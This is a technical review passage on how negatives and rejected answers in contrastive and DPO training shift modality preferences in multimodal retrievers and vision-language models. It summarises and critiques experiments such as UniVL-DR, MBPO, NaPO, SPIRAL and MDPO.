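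Chen, He and colleagues (2024) give a more formal derivation in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. They assume that one response in a set comes from the ideal model and the rest come from the reference model, and they train a model to identify the first. When the set has two responses and the better one is treated as certainly correct, the loss is exactly the DPO loss. *InfoPO* (2025) reaches the same result starting from mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

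### Differences between the losses

InfoNCE compares a retriever's scores directly, without a reference model. If the retriever already favours text and the negatives are modality-balanced, text negatives outscore image positives and raise the loss, so training reduces the preference for text. DPO compares only how far each response's log-probability has moved from a frozen reference model, so every pair starts with a loss of 0.693, regardless of which response the model ranks higher.

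In the two-weight model, $b$ measures the change since the start of DPO. Balanced pairs would leave it at 0, so the old preference would remain. Chen, Tan and colleagues point out that the implicit reward reflects the model's absolute preferences when the reference model gives all items about the same probability. The difference between the losses then largely disappears.

A contrastive retrieval loss usually compares each positive with many negatives, often the documents paired with other queries in the same training batch. A DPO pair has only one negative, so a developer has to balance the modalities across pairs.

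The third difference is that making one response less likely under a language model makes others more likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1. A retriever's score for a document is a single similarity, and lowering it need not raise the score of another document.

### DPO adapted to a retriever

*Guiding Cross-Modal Representations with MLLM Priors via Preference Alignment* (Zhao, Luan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAPLE, which trains a retriever with a modified DPO loss. MAPLE assumes that the reference model gives every candidate the same probability, so the reference terms cancel. It then replaces log-probabilities with similarities multiplied by β. For one pair, the resulting loss is InfoNCE with a single negative and β = 1/τ, except that the pair is also weighted.

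MAPLE gets its preferences from another multimodal model. It prompts that model to say whether an image and a text match, and scores each candidate by comparing the model's scores for "yes" and "no". Pairs of candidates whose scores differ more get more weight.

The two candidates in a MAPLE preference pair always share a modality. Both are images for a text query and both are texts for an image query, so any bonus for a modality cancels out.

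Zhao and colleagues tested the effect on Winoground, which requires a model to match two similar images with the right captions. The score for choosing images was 20.5% with an ordinary contrastive loss and 34.7% with the pairwise preference loss alone. But the preference loss alone also reduced accuracy in finding captions for ordinary photographs from 74.0% to 51.9%. Using both losses gave 26.8% for choosing images on Winoground and 71.2% for finding captions.

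Adding a version of MAPLE's preference loss that ranks a whole list of candidates also reduced the gap between text–image and text–text similarities, by 21% on Winoground and 16% on MMVP, another test of fine visual distinctions. No preference pair compared an image candidate with a text candidate, so the change probably came through weights that the model uses for both modalities. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how the smaller gap affects competition between images and text in searches over mixed collections.

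### Why unequal negatives favour one collection

Liu and colleagues built their retriever, UniVL-DR, to search images and text together. They explain the risk of unequal negatives by splitting the InfoNCE loss by modality:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{s^+}{\tau} + \log\left(e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{k_1} e^{s_i^{\text{image}}/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{k_2} e^{s_j^{\text{text}}/\tau}\right)$$

Here $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of image and text negatives, and $s_i^{\text{image}}$ and $s_j^{\text{text}}$ are their similarities to the query. The first term rewards similarity between the query and the positive, and the two sums penalise similarity to the negatives. If $k_2$ is larger than $k_1$, the model can reduce the total penalty by moving queries away from the whole text collection, without learning which passages are relevant.

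This also moves queries away from relevant passages, so whether it helps depends on the positives. Suppose half the positives are images, each query has two negatives, τ is 0.01, and the untrained model gives every document the same similarity. Now suppose the model lowers the similarity of all text by 0.02.

| Situation | Loss when the positive is an image | Loss when the positive is text | Average loss |
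|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| After, with two text negatives | 0.24 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| After, with one negative of each modality | 0.76 | 2.24 | 1.50 |

With two text negatives, the change makes every image positive easier to pick out. It does not increase the loss when the positive is text, because the positive and negatives shift together. With one negative of each modality, text positives now score below image negatives, and the average loss rises.

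A mixture of two text negatives and one image negative gives a result in between. The loss is lowest when the model reduces the similarity of text by about 0.0055, and any larger reduction raises the loss. A few counterexamples can therefore keep the preference small, even when the numbers of text and image negatives are unequal.

### The UniVL-DR experiment

The experiment used WebQA, a set of questions answerable from web images or Wikipedia passages. The collection contained 389,750 images and 787,697 passages. Of the 4,966 test questions, 2,511 needed an image and 2,455 needed text, so neither modality was much more likely to be the right one.

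Liu and colleagues started from OpenAI's CLIP, a model with separate image and text encoders trained on 400 million image–text pairs. They first trained it on WebQA with negatives from the same batch. They then continued training with hard negatives sampled from the top 100 documents retrieved for each question. The balanced version used one image and one text negative per question.

They report mean reciprocal rank at 10 (MRR@10). A question's score is 1 if the first relevant document is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, or 0 if the top ten contain no relevant document. MRR@10 is the average score over all questions, multiplied here by 100.

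| Hard negatives | MRR@10, text only | MRR@10, images only | MRR@10, mixed | Images in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.75 | 60.61 | 48.83 | 26.82% |
| Text only | 54.92 | 52.88 | 36.26 | 91.74% |
| Images only | 55.85 | 66.51 | 33.49 | 1.97% |
| Two texts, one image | 59.18 | 65.15 | 61.64 | 49.53% |
| One text, two images | 57.86 | 66.23 | 61.20 | 47.88% |
| Random from the top 100 | 59.85 | 64.80 | 61.72 | 50.01% |
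| One of each | 60.58 | 65.21 | 62.29 | 49.11% |

Training with text negatives biased the results towards images, and training with image negatives biased them towards text, as the loss predicts. The starting model, questions and collection were the same in both cases. Plots of the vectors point to the same mechanism, with queries clustering near the image documents after training with text negatives and near the text documents after training with image negatives.

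The balanced model also kept images and text in separate regions, but it mapped different queries to different regions. This preference is warranted because some WebQA questions need an image and others need a passage.

The evidence for exact balance is much weaker. Both two-to-one mixtures and random sampling produced between 47% and 51% images, and their mixed scores were within about a point of the balanced model's. Liu and colleagues report one result per setting, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs. The two-to-one mixtures also used three negatives per question, while the balanced version used two. These details could matter for a gap of half a point, but they are unlikely to explain a swing from 2% to 92%.

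Negatives were probably not the main source of the starting model's preference for text. Liu and colleagues attribute it to unbalanced negatives, but balancing them within each batch raised the share of images only from 26.82% to 30.35%. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) offers the more likely explanation that CLIP's vectors form separate clusters for images and text, so a text query is usually closer to text documents, whatever they contain. Sun and colleagues find that newer retrievers also rank irrelevant text too highly in mixed collections.

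This starting preference may explain why random sampling worked so well. When a model ranks text too highly, most of its hard negatives will usually be text, and training against them pushes the model back towards images. A developer who sets the source of the negatives in advance loses this correction.

Each image document combined a picture with its caption, and UniVL-DR added the two vectors together. In an earlier test on image questions, a CLIP retriever scored 17.74 with pictures alone, 58.17 with captions alone and 59.95 with both. The bias experiment therefore shows a preference between text documents and captioned pictures. Pictures without captions might produce a different amount of bias.

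### Why ordinary tests can miss the bias

Of all the models, the one with image-only negatives scored highest when searching only images (66.51) and lowest when searching both collections (33.49). A developer who tested the models only on image search would have chosen the worst one for mixed search.

The same results provide an estimate of how many points each model loses by confusing the collections. If a model always searched the right collection, its mixed score would be the average of its two single-modality scores, weighted by the number of test questions. That average is 61.2 for image-only negatives, 27.8 points above the actual score, and 53.9 for text-only negatives, 17.6 points above. The difference is only 0.6 points for both balanced and random negatives, so the balanced model's small advantage over random sampling came from better ranking within each modality.

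Text-only negatives also hurt retrieval within a modality, lowering the image score from 60.61 to 52.88. This is consistent with lost content learning, because the model never had to choose between two images during this stage of training. But with image-only negatives, the text score rose from 51.75 to 55.85. The captions may have helped, because the text encoder could learn from them even when every negative was an image document.

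### Negatives that make a model use a neglected modality

A retriever can also ignore part of a document. *Modality-Balanced Embedding for Video Retrieval* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2022) reports this in a search model for the short-video platform Kuaishou. The model combined a frame from each video and text such as its title and hashtags into one vector. For most videos, this vector's similarity to the frame was less than 0.3 times its similarity to the text.

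Wang and colleagues give two reasons. The queries were text, which made them easier to match with titles than with frames. The training data also came from the logs of a search engine that relied mainly on text matching, so text alone could identify most of the relevant videos. Random negatives did not change this, because usually neither their titles nor their frames matched the query.

Wang and colleagues addressed this with modality-shuffled negatives, which keep a relevant video's text but replace its frame with one from another video in the batch. For a search about making dumplings, the positive might have a dumpling title and a frame showing dumplings, while the negative has the same title and a frame from a football match. Because the text is identical, the model needs the frame to tell them apart. They made 32 of these negatives for each video and added a separate InfoNCE term for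 them.

Precision@10, the share of the top ten results that are relevant, was 45.58% for a text-only model and 46.53% for the original model with both modalities. Adding the shuffled negatives raised it to 50.52%. Wang and colleagues also tried a dynamic margin, which makes the loss larger for positives whose frames match the query. The margin raised Precision@10 to 47.75% alone and to 51.10% with the shuffled negatives.

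In a week-long test on 10% of the platform's traffic, watch time rose by 1.509%. That test added the complete new retriever to the existing search system, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the negatives. The offline comparison isolates their effect and is good evidence that carefully chosen negatives can make a model use a modality it had neglected.

Shuffling can introduce its own shortcut. A frame and a title from different videos often don't match, so the model could learn to give such combinations low scores without checking whether the frame suits the query. Wang and colleagues did not test for this.

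*MiMIC* (2026) describes newer retrievers that still ignore the visual part of documents containing both images and text. One of its remedies is to remove captions at random during training so that the model has to rely on the image.

### How far the retrieval evidence applies to DPO

The UniVL-DR result applies most directly to candidate pairs, because their members are also documents. The bridge case has the same structure as training with text-only negatives, so a DPO-style loss would push a reranker trained on it towards images in the same way.

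The size of the effect could still differ. A retriever encodes the query and document separately, while a reranker usually reads them together (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*). UniVL-DR could gain an advantage by moving its query vectors away from a whole region of documents. A reranker has no separate query vector to move, but it can learn a bias that varies with the question. The reference model also matters, because DPO adds any new preference to whatever preference the model started with.

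The analogy is looser for generated answers. Jin and colleagues treat the prompt as a query, all possible responses as the collection and the generated response as the retrieved document. At each step, the language model compares a vector for the text so far with a vector for each possible next token, much as a retriever compares a query with documents. Using this analogy, they add multiple negatives, hard negatives and larger candidate lists to preference training, and report an average relative improvement of 38.9% on AlpacaEval2, a test of how well models follow instructions.

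But every response in that collection is text, so the model has no image collection to favour or avoid. In a one-sided dataset of response pairs, most rejected answers instead follow one input, such as the passage about an overcast sky. To exploit this pattern, the model has to identify which input an answer came from. This is harder than recognising whether a document is an image, so the preference might form more slowly or apply only to some kinds of question. The retrieval results make such a preference plausible but don't show how large it would be.

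Modality-shuffled negatives are closer to input pairs, because both keep one part of the input fixed and change another. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, however, the model scored the altered video as a candidate. In an input pair, the altered image is part of the prompt, and the model scores a response to that prompt. The partition functions for the two prompts need not cancel, a complication that the video retriever did not have.

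## DPO with rejected answers that come from one modality

When the rejected answers in a DPO dataset are all based on an image, training can shift a model's trust from images to text. Lee and colleagues trained a vision-language model on such pairs, then gave it two false passages together, one as text and one as an image. When the image came first, the model favoured the text much more than it had before training, a shift in the direction the gradient predicts. But they did not repeat the experiment with rejected answers based on text, so it is weaker evidence than the UniVL-DR retrieval results.

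Other developers deliberately create rejected answers that come from one modality. Many vision-language models rely too little on images, so these developers use answers that a model wrote without a proper view of the image as the rejected ones. To judge either kind of training, a developer has to measure which modality the model follows, and the result depends heavily on the test.

### Measuring which modality a model follows

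To establish a model's prior answers, Lee and colleagues ask each question five times without any passage and keep the question only if all five answers agree. They then add the contradictory passage and ask three more times, counting the model as following the passage only if all three responses give the passage's answer. As in their single-passage test, the image-over-text gap is the difference between the rates for image and text, divided by their sum, as a percentage.

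The gap is 100 for a model that only follows images and −100 for one that only follows text. A model that follows images on 60% of questions and text on 20% has a gap of 50, but so does a model with rates of 3% and 1%, so the raw rates matter too.

A harder version of the test gives the model two passages at once, one as text and one as an image, which support different wrong answers. Lee and colleagues run each pair twice, swapping which passage becomes the image, so the content cannot favour either modality.

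They tested 13 models on two datasets. The conflicting passages in ConflictQA were written separately, while NQ-Swap takes a real passage and replaces the answer with another name. On ConflictQA, eight of the 13 models favoured a different modality when the order changed, and seven of those eight favoured whichever passage came last. These are some of the gaps:

| Model | Image first | Text first |
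|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.41 | 84.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.80 | 63.37 |
| Qwen3-Omni | −38.24 | 79.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −68.98 | 73.82 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93.03 | 58.77 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −81.64 | −85.65 |

Reversing the order changed which passage Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed on 60% of the questions. Averaging over the two orders would give this model a gap near zero and hide two strong preferences.

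On NQ-Swap, Lee and colleagues count six models that reversed preference. The true number may be seven, because their two figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the image first have opposite signs. The normalised gap is 33.10, but the plain difference between the two rates is −20.18 points.

Order alone does not seem to explain the reversals. When both passages were text, or both were images, the gap (presumably between the two positions in that case) stayed within 21 points of zero for every model. Strong order effects appeared only when the modalities differed.

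A gap can also come from the way a model prepares its images. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL LLaVA's image preparation, which splits a picture into views of 336 by 336 pixels, without changing the model's weights. Its single-passage gap on NQ-Swap went from 9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's. Small views may make rendered text harder to read, in which case much of LLaVA's apparent preference for text could come from difficulty reading the images.

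Whether a passage appeared as text or as an image also affected ordinary question answering. Lee and colleagues placed a passage that answered the question among nine irrelevant text passages. When the useful passage was in the middle, rendering it as an image raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 6.59 points on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The image may simply have stood out because the other passages were text.

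### Preferences in models that also take audio

Omni-modal models take text, images and audio together. *Beyond Text-Dominance* tested ten of them on 1,000 examples in which each modality supported a different answer. Eight models chose the image's answer in more than half of the examples, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 82%. No model chose the audio's answer in more than 21% of them.

The other two models, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni, each chose the text's answer in 52% of examples, but both favoured the image when only text and image were in conflict. The modality a model favours can therefore depend on which modalities are in the prompt.

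*Beyond Text-Dominance* also trained small classifiers to predict a model's choice from its internal activity at each layer. These classifiers were reliable only at the middle and later layers, which suggests that the preference develops as the language model combines the inputs.

*Tri-PvP* (2026) identifies a confound in many such tests. A photograph of a dog is perceptual evidence, while a written statement that there is a dog is propositional evidence. A test that sets photographs against written statements therefore varies both the form and the modality of the evidence. *Tri-PvP* presents image and audio evidence in both forms, and finds that most models rely more on the perceptual form in images but more on the propositional form in audio.

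*Beyond Text-Dominance* has this confound because its text consists of statements such as "the bird is squawking". Lee and colleagues avoid it by using the same kind of written passage in both modalities, but their results may not apply to photographs.

Work on audio language models offers two more controls. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) presents contradictory speech and text in both orders and finds that the models strongly favour the text. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) compares conflicts between audio and text with conflicts between two texts, using the same cues about which source is reliable. A model that is just bad at following instructions should fail in both cases, so the difference between them isolates the effect of modality.

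### Rejecting answers that follow a misleading image

For their DPO test, Lee and colleagues made 1,834 preference pairs from NQ-Swap. Each pair comes with a factual question and an image of a passage that contains a false answer. If a bridge opened in 1894 but the image gives 1932, "1894" is the chosen response and "1932" is the rejected one. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these pairs for one epoch with β = 0.1, using LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights.

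In the two-weight model, every one of these pairs has $d = -1$, because the rejected answer follows the image and the chosen answer does not. Training should therefore push the model away from images. Lee and colleagues tested the result on two-passage conflicts from ConflictQA, and compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, a prompt and a method called steering:

| Method | Image first: before | Image first: after | Text first: before | Text first: after |
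|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −68.89 | −88.08 | 68.47 | 65.57 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −68.97 | −67.07 | 73.82 | 52.04 |
| Prompt to use both modalities | −68.97 | −17.54 | 73.82 | 45.69 |
| Strongest steering towards text | −38.64 | −86.96 | 77.77 | 60.00 |

The starting figures differ partly because Lee and colleagues used different software for some runs, and they tested steering on only part of the dataset.

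After DPO, both gaps moved towards text, as expected from the gradient. The change with the text first is only 2.90 points, which could easily be chance. After filtering, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 135 passage pairs on ConflictQA, or 270 inputs in each order, so each gap has a standard error of roughly four or five points. The 19.19-point change with the image first is too large to dismiss as chance.

The model's average rate of following the image fell from 41.11% to 38.15% after training. If the share of answers that followed either passage was the same in both orders, as it nearly was before training, the published gaps imply that its rate of following the text rose from about 41% to 48%. Both passages were false, so the model would have shifted from following one false passage to following the other, rather than simply following false passages less often.

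Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it answers, produced a similar pattern. The vector came from comparing cases in which the model followed the text with cases in which it followed the image. This similarity supports interpreting the DPO result as a general shift towards text.

It is much less certain that the rejected answers caused the shift. Every image in the training data was misleading, and every chosen answer contradicted its image, so a model could learn to distrust images from the chosen answers alone. The supervised fine-tuning result suggests that this happens, because that method uses no rejected answers yet reduced the model's preference for the image by almost 22 points when the text came first.

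Supervised fine-tuning also had a better overall result. The model followed misleading single images less often (83.26% instead of 92.89%) and reliable ones slightly more often (83.93% instead of 80.36%), so it had become at least somewhat more selective about images. Lee and colleagues tested the DPO model only on conflicts between false passages, so it could also have become less likely to follow accurate images.

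The comparison does not show that supervised fine-tuning is better in general, because the fine-tuning used 786 examples of images that contradict a written claim in addition to the same number of NQ-Swap examples, and its learning rate was twice as high. The prompt brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B closer to balance than either kind of training, but it also moved GPT-5.4 from 1.80 to 71.26 with the image first, so it is not a reliable fix.

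A matched control would train the same model on the same questions, with the false passages as plain text. If the model then shifted towards images, that would be strong evidence that the modality of the rejected answers determines the direction of the shift. If it moved towards text again, something else about the training would have to be the cause. The existing test also covers only one model and rendered text.

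### Rejecting answers written without the image

Vision-language models often answer from what is usually true instead of what a picture shows. A model might say that a polar bear is brown because most bears are. To correct this, developers pair a good answer with a rejected one that barely uses the image. In these pairs $d$ is +1, so training pushes the model to rely more on images.

If training pushes the model too far towards images, it could follow an image even when the accompanying text is more reliable. Testing for this over-correction requires cases where the image is misleading, such as a photograph of the wrong bridge next to an accurate passage.

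The InternVL project (2024) describes one way to produce these rejected answers on a large scale. InternVL2-8B answers a question about an image, and the full answer becomes the chosen response. The developers then cut that answer in half and have the same model complete it without the image. The new completion becomes the rejected response. They use this method for questions without a clear right answer, and sort responses by correctness when there is one.

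Yu and colleagues report that the resulting dataset, MMPR, has 3.25 million examples, and they classify its image-free pairs as differing only in text. During training, the model scores both responses with the image present.

InternVL's method requires only that a completion written without the image contain more hallucinations (invented details) than one written with it, so the chosen answers need not be perfect. This should hold on average but can fail for individual pairs. For example, if the first half of an answer already says that a red bus is waiting outside a station, a model can write a sensible second half without the image.

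The shared first half also limits what DPO can learn. Its tokens have the same log-ratios in both responses, and these cancel in the loss. The loss therefore depends only on the second half, which was generated with the image in one response and without it in the other.

Yu and colleagues report that training on MMPR improved reasoning. The training loss combines DPO with a term that scores each response separately and a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response, so we cannot attribute the improvement to the image-free answers alone. A gain in reasoning also does not rule out over-correction.

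### Rejecting answers from an altered image

Removing the image can produce rejected answers that are too easy to spot. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, try to make more convincing ones. Their method, MBPO, starts by selecting chosen answers that depend strongly on the image. It measures this dependence with the image information gain:

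$$\text{IIG} = \log p(y \mid m, x) - \log p(y \mid m_{\text{blank}}, x)$$

Here $m_{\text{blank}}$ is a blank image of the same size as $m$. If an answer has a probability of 0.20 with the real image and 0.02 with the blank one, its gain is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. An answer that the model could have guessed from the question alone has a gain near zero.

MBPO selects 10,000 high-gain answers from an existing instruction dataset. For each answer, it makes 20 small changes to the image's pixels, each of which lowers the probability of that answer. The model then answers the same question using the altered image, and this new answer becomes the rejected response. Training pairs both the selected answer and the rejected response with the original image.

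In one example, Qwen2-VL-7B was asked which historical landmarks are visible. Given the altered image, it named the Colosseum and the Pantheon. When the image had random noise instead, it answered only that there was a castle. The first answer is the more useful negative because it is specific, plausible for the question and drawn from the model's own priors.

MBPO replaces the DPO loss with a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same question. Chosen answers get a reward of 2 and rejected answers get 0, so training pushes the model toward chosen answers and away from rejected ones with equal strength. In DPO, this push weakens as the model learns to rank a pair correctly. MBPO's rewards stay fixed, so it limits changes to the model with a cap on each update and a penalty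 for drifting from the reference model.

MBPO also trains on about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions. The model generates 16 answers to each, and the correct ones earn a reward. Liu and colleagues tested MBPO's parts separately on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first column below gives the percentage of responses that mention an object absent from the image. MM-Vet is a general test of vision-language ability.

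| Training | Responses with absent objects | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 62.2 |
| Rejected answers from random noise | 12.4 | 61.5 |
| Rejected answers from altered images | 7.5 | 61.3 |
| Questions with checkable answers only | 9.1 | 63.0 |
| Full MBPO | 6.4 | 64.4 |

The comparison between random noise and altered images is the most informative because it changes only how the rejected answers were produced. It is good evidence that the choice of negatives affects how faithfully a model describes an image. In Qwen2-VL-7B, hallucinations likewise fell from 10.9% to 10.2% with random noise and to 7.8% with altered images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the altered-image answers alone did not improve the MM-Vet score.

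Liu and colleagues found that the information gain of the chosen answers rose during training, which suggests that the model was using the image more. The model may also have learned to tell the answers apart by wording, since the chosen ones come from an instruction dataset and the rejected ones from the model itself. But learning the wording should raise the probability of the chosen answers with a blank image too, leaving the information gain about the same.

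Their benchmarks showed little general damage. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 82.6 to 82.5 on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and from 83.2 to 83.1 on MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding. But none of the benchmarks pairs a misleading image with accurate text, so over-correction remains untested. An over-corrected model could even have a higher information gain, since the measure rises with dependence on the image whether or not the image is accurate.

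### Rejecting answers that rely too much on either modality

MMPR's image-free pairs and MBPO's altered images only discourage answers that neglect the image. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, add two kinds of rejected answers, one biased toward language and the other toward vision. They start with RLAIF-V, an existing preference dataset, and have LLaVA-v1.5-7B generate two more answers for each question. They produce the language-biased answer by hiding the image, so the model has to rely on the question and its general knowledge. The vision-biased answer comes from hiding the text, which tends to make the model describe the picture without addressing the question.

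Some of these answers turn out to be good. Without an image, a model may say that a bear is brown, which is right if the photograph shows a brown bear. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the DPO loss for the added answers with Noise-Aware Preference Optimization (NaPO):

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1 - \sigma(M)^q}{q}$$

where $M$ is the reward margin and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the DPO loss. Differentiating it shows that the weight on each pair is $\sigma(M)^q\,\sigma(-M)$, compared with $\sigma(-M)$ in DPO. For a pair with a margin of −2, the DPO weight is 0.88, while the NaPO weight with $q = 1$ is only 0.10. A pair reaches such a margin only if the rest of the training has pulled the model the other way, which may mean that its label is wrong.

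The method adjusts $q$ during training according to the margins. It also gives more weight to whichever type of rejected answer has the larger margin.

Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting models on VLind-Bench, which has one score for resisting language priors and another for resisting common-sense bias. They treat the second as a measure of visual bias. Higher scores are better on both. The last column gives the percentage of responses that mention absent objects.

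| Added rejected answers | Loss for added answers | Common-sense bias | Language priors | Responses with absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.4 | 25.4 | 32.0 |
| Language-biased | DPO | 44.7 | 29.9 | 28.3 |
| Vision-biased | DPO | 55.3 | 28.5 | 27.7 |
| Both | DPO | 43.4 | 32.2 | 29.0 |
| Language-biased | NaPO | 40.4 | 36.4 | 28.0 |
| Vision-biased | NaPO | 62.3 | 31.4 | 26.3 |
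| Both (full method) | NaPO | 58.9 | 44.0 | 25.7 |

The full method's advantage does not come only from more data. With the same number of training pairs as RLAIF-V, a random mixture of the three types still scored 51.3 on common-sense bias and 40.9 on language priors. The gains were smaller for the larger LLaVA-v1.5-13B, which Zhang and colleagues trained for one epoch instead of four. It scored 42.1 on common-sense bias and 25.1 on language priors, compared with 37.1 and 21.2 after DPO on RLAIF-V.

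The two DPO rows with a single type of added rejected answer use the same questions, chosen answers and original rejected answers, so they differ in little besides the modality that the added answers rely on. Rejecting vision-biased answers raised the model's score for resisting language priors from 25.4 to 28.5. That score should have fallen if the training had simply taught the model to avoid images. Rejecting language-biased answers also did not lower the score for common-sense bias.

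These results count against the idea that one-sided rejected answers always produce a damaging preference. But they do not contradict the gradient argument, because training still included the original RLAIF-V pairs, which may have limited any drift. Many of the vision-biased answers were general captions that did not answer the question, so rejecting them could teach the model to be relevant rather than to distrust images. The vision-biased answers also differed greatly in length from the chosen answers, which gave the model another way to tell them apart.

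Zhang and colleagues conclude that language-biased answers are more effective against language priors and vision-biased answers against common-sense bias. Their results support the claim about common-sense bias well, with a difference of more than ten points under either loss. The claim about language priors is doubtful. With DPO, the difference is only 1.4 points. With NaPO, vision-biased answers score 31.4 in the table of variants, but 41.4 in another table for what appears to be the same model. The higher score would exceed the 36.4 for language-biased answers.

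Using both types of rejected answer was not always better than using one. With DPO, the combination scored highest on language priors but lower on common-sense bias than either type alone. As in retrieval, equal numbers of each type do not necessarily affect the model equally, and here one type may also contain more mislabelled answers.

VLind-Bench tests for bias in both directions, which makes it a broader check than MBPO's, but it does not test whether the model prefers a misleading image to an accurate passage. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether bias is always harmful.

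### Rejected answers from images that do not oppose images

A dataset can take all its rejected answers from images without rewarding the model for discounting images. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, a method called SPIRAL. The paper is about vision-text compression, which turns long documents into images so that a model has fewer tokens to process. In the paper's tests, this reduced the average input from 20,673 tokens to 8,145.

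The saving comes with lower accuracy. On VTCBench, which tests retrieval, reasoning and memory over long documents, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.60 when given the documents as text and 35.10 when given them as images. SPIRAL uses the model's better performance on text to improve its performance on images. One of its two versions uses DPO.

For the DPO version, the model's answer to a question from the original text is the chosen response, and its answer from the rendered image is the rejected one. Liang and colleagues remove pairs in which the two answers are nearly identical or the text-based answer is clearly bad. During training, the model scores both responses with the rendered image as input, without the original text.

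Suppose a document gives a bridge's opening year as 1894, and the model reads the year correctly when the document is text but misreads it as 1884 when the document is an image. The chosen response is "1894" and the rejected one is "1884". The image shows 1894, so the model can lower its loss by reading the image more accurately. Ignoring the image would not help, because the model would then have no information about which year was right.

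In the pairs that Lee and colleagues made, the image supports the rejected answer, so attending less to the image lowers the loss. In SPIRAL's pairs, the image supports the chosen answer. The direction of training depends on whether agreeing with a modality predicts rejection. The modality the model used to generate the rejected answer may not reliably indicate this.

DPO raised Qwen3-VL-8B's VTCBench score from 35.10 to 53.77 and InternVL3.5-8B's from 13.46 to 20.33. Several other results suggest that Qwen3-VL-8B became better at reading images. When Liang and colleagues made severe changes to the fonts, colours and spacing, the model's score dropped by 14.9 points before DPO and by only 2.6 after. DPO also improved its results on four other benchmarks, including 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several documents and where the score rose from 40.94 to 48.16.

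Some of the DPO model's improvement on VTCBench must have come from practice, because its training data included similar tasks. Better reading cannot explain all of it, since the model scored 44.17 on the reasoning tasks, while the untrained model scored 37.26 even with the original text.

Training without the rejected answers also produced some of the gain. Supervised fine-tuning, which used only the text-based answers, reached 48.43 with the largest training set. With 10,000 examples it scored 45.37, slightly ahead of DPO at 43.29. DPO overtook it as the dataset grew, so the rejected answers may have become more useful with scale, although the two methods also use different losses.

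Liang and colleagues found that DPO brought the model's predictions from images much closer to its predictions from text. But a model can read both forms equally well and still favour one when they disagree. They did not measure this preference. In their tests, the document appears only as an image and the question only as text, so the model never has to choose between conflicting sources. Running the two-passage test on Qwen3-VL-8B before and after SPIRAL, in both orders, would show whether the preference had changed.

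## Pairs that vary only the response, and the neglected image

A model can also learn to ignore images for reasons unrelated to the modality of the negatives. In a typical DPO dataset for vision-language models, both responses in a pair answer the same question about the same image, so the model may be able to tell them apart using only the text.

Suppose a photograph shows a kettle on a stove and the user asks for a description. The chosen response mentions the kettle and the stove, while the rejected response adds a violin lying in the sink. Checking the photograph would reveal the mistake, but someone would probably reject that response even without seeing the photograph, because violins are rarely in sinks.

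### How text alone can satisfy a pair

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split a model's preference for the chosen response into two parts:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m, x)} = \Delta_t + \Delta_m, \qquad \Delta_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

The text part, $\Delta_t$, is the model's preference without the image, and the image part, $\Delta_m$, is what the image adds. The DPO loss depends on how far the sum of the two parts has moved from the reference model's sum, so the same gain in either part lowers the loss by the same amount.

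Suppose the reference model has a text part of 0.2 and an image part of 0.3, and training raises the total from 0.5 to 2.5. With β at 0.1, the reward margin is 0.2 and the loss is 0.598. The loss is the same whether the text part has risen to 2.2 or the image part has risen to 2.3, but in the first case the model has learned nothing from the photograph.

Wording is often the easier feature to learn, so gradient starvation can occur here too, with a text cue in place of modality.

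Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, point out that DPO compares the two responses under a single fixed input, so nothing in the loss rewards the model for preferring the right response more strongly when it has more information. They tested this by giving models an image with and without a helpful caption. In models trained with DPO or its variants SimPO and RDPO, the caption barely changed the reward margin.

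That result is weaker evidence about images than it may seem, because the image was present in both conditions and a caption that repeated its contents might reasonably have changed little. But the caption was text, so the result suggests that DPO can lead a model to neglect any part of its input, not only images.

### DPO with the images removed

In *MDPO*, Wang and colleagues were the first to clearly diagnose the problem. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs from a dataset called Silkie, then repeated the training with every image removed. They compared the two models on MMHalBench, which has 96 questions about images and uses GPT-4 to score each response from 0 to 6. The model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

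Ordinary DPO had raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement to lose by training without the images. The experiment is good evidence that the images contributed almost nothing to training, but it does not establish that the trained model ignores images when it answers questions.

Adding more preference pairs did not steadily improve the DPO model either. This would make sense if the model had learned a rule that uses only the text, because more pairs of the same kind would teach it the same rule again.

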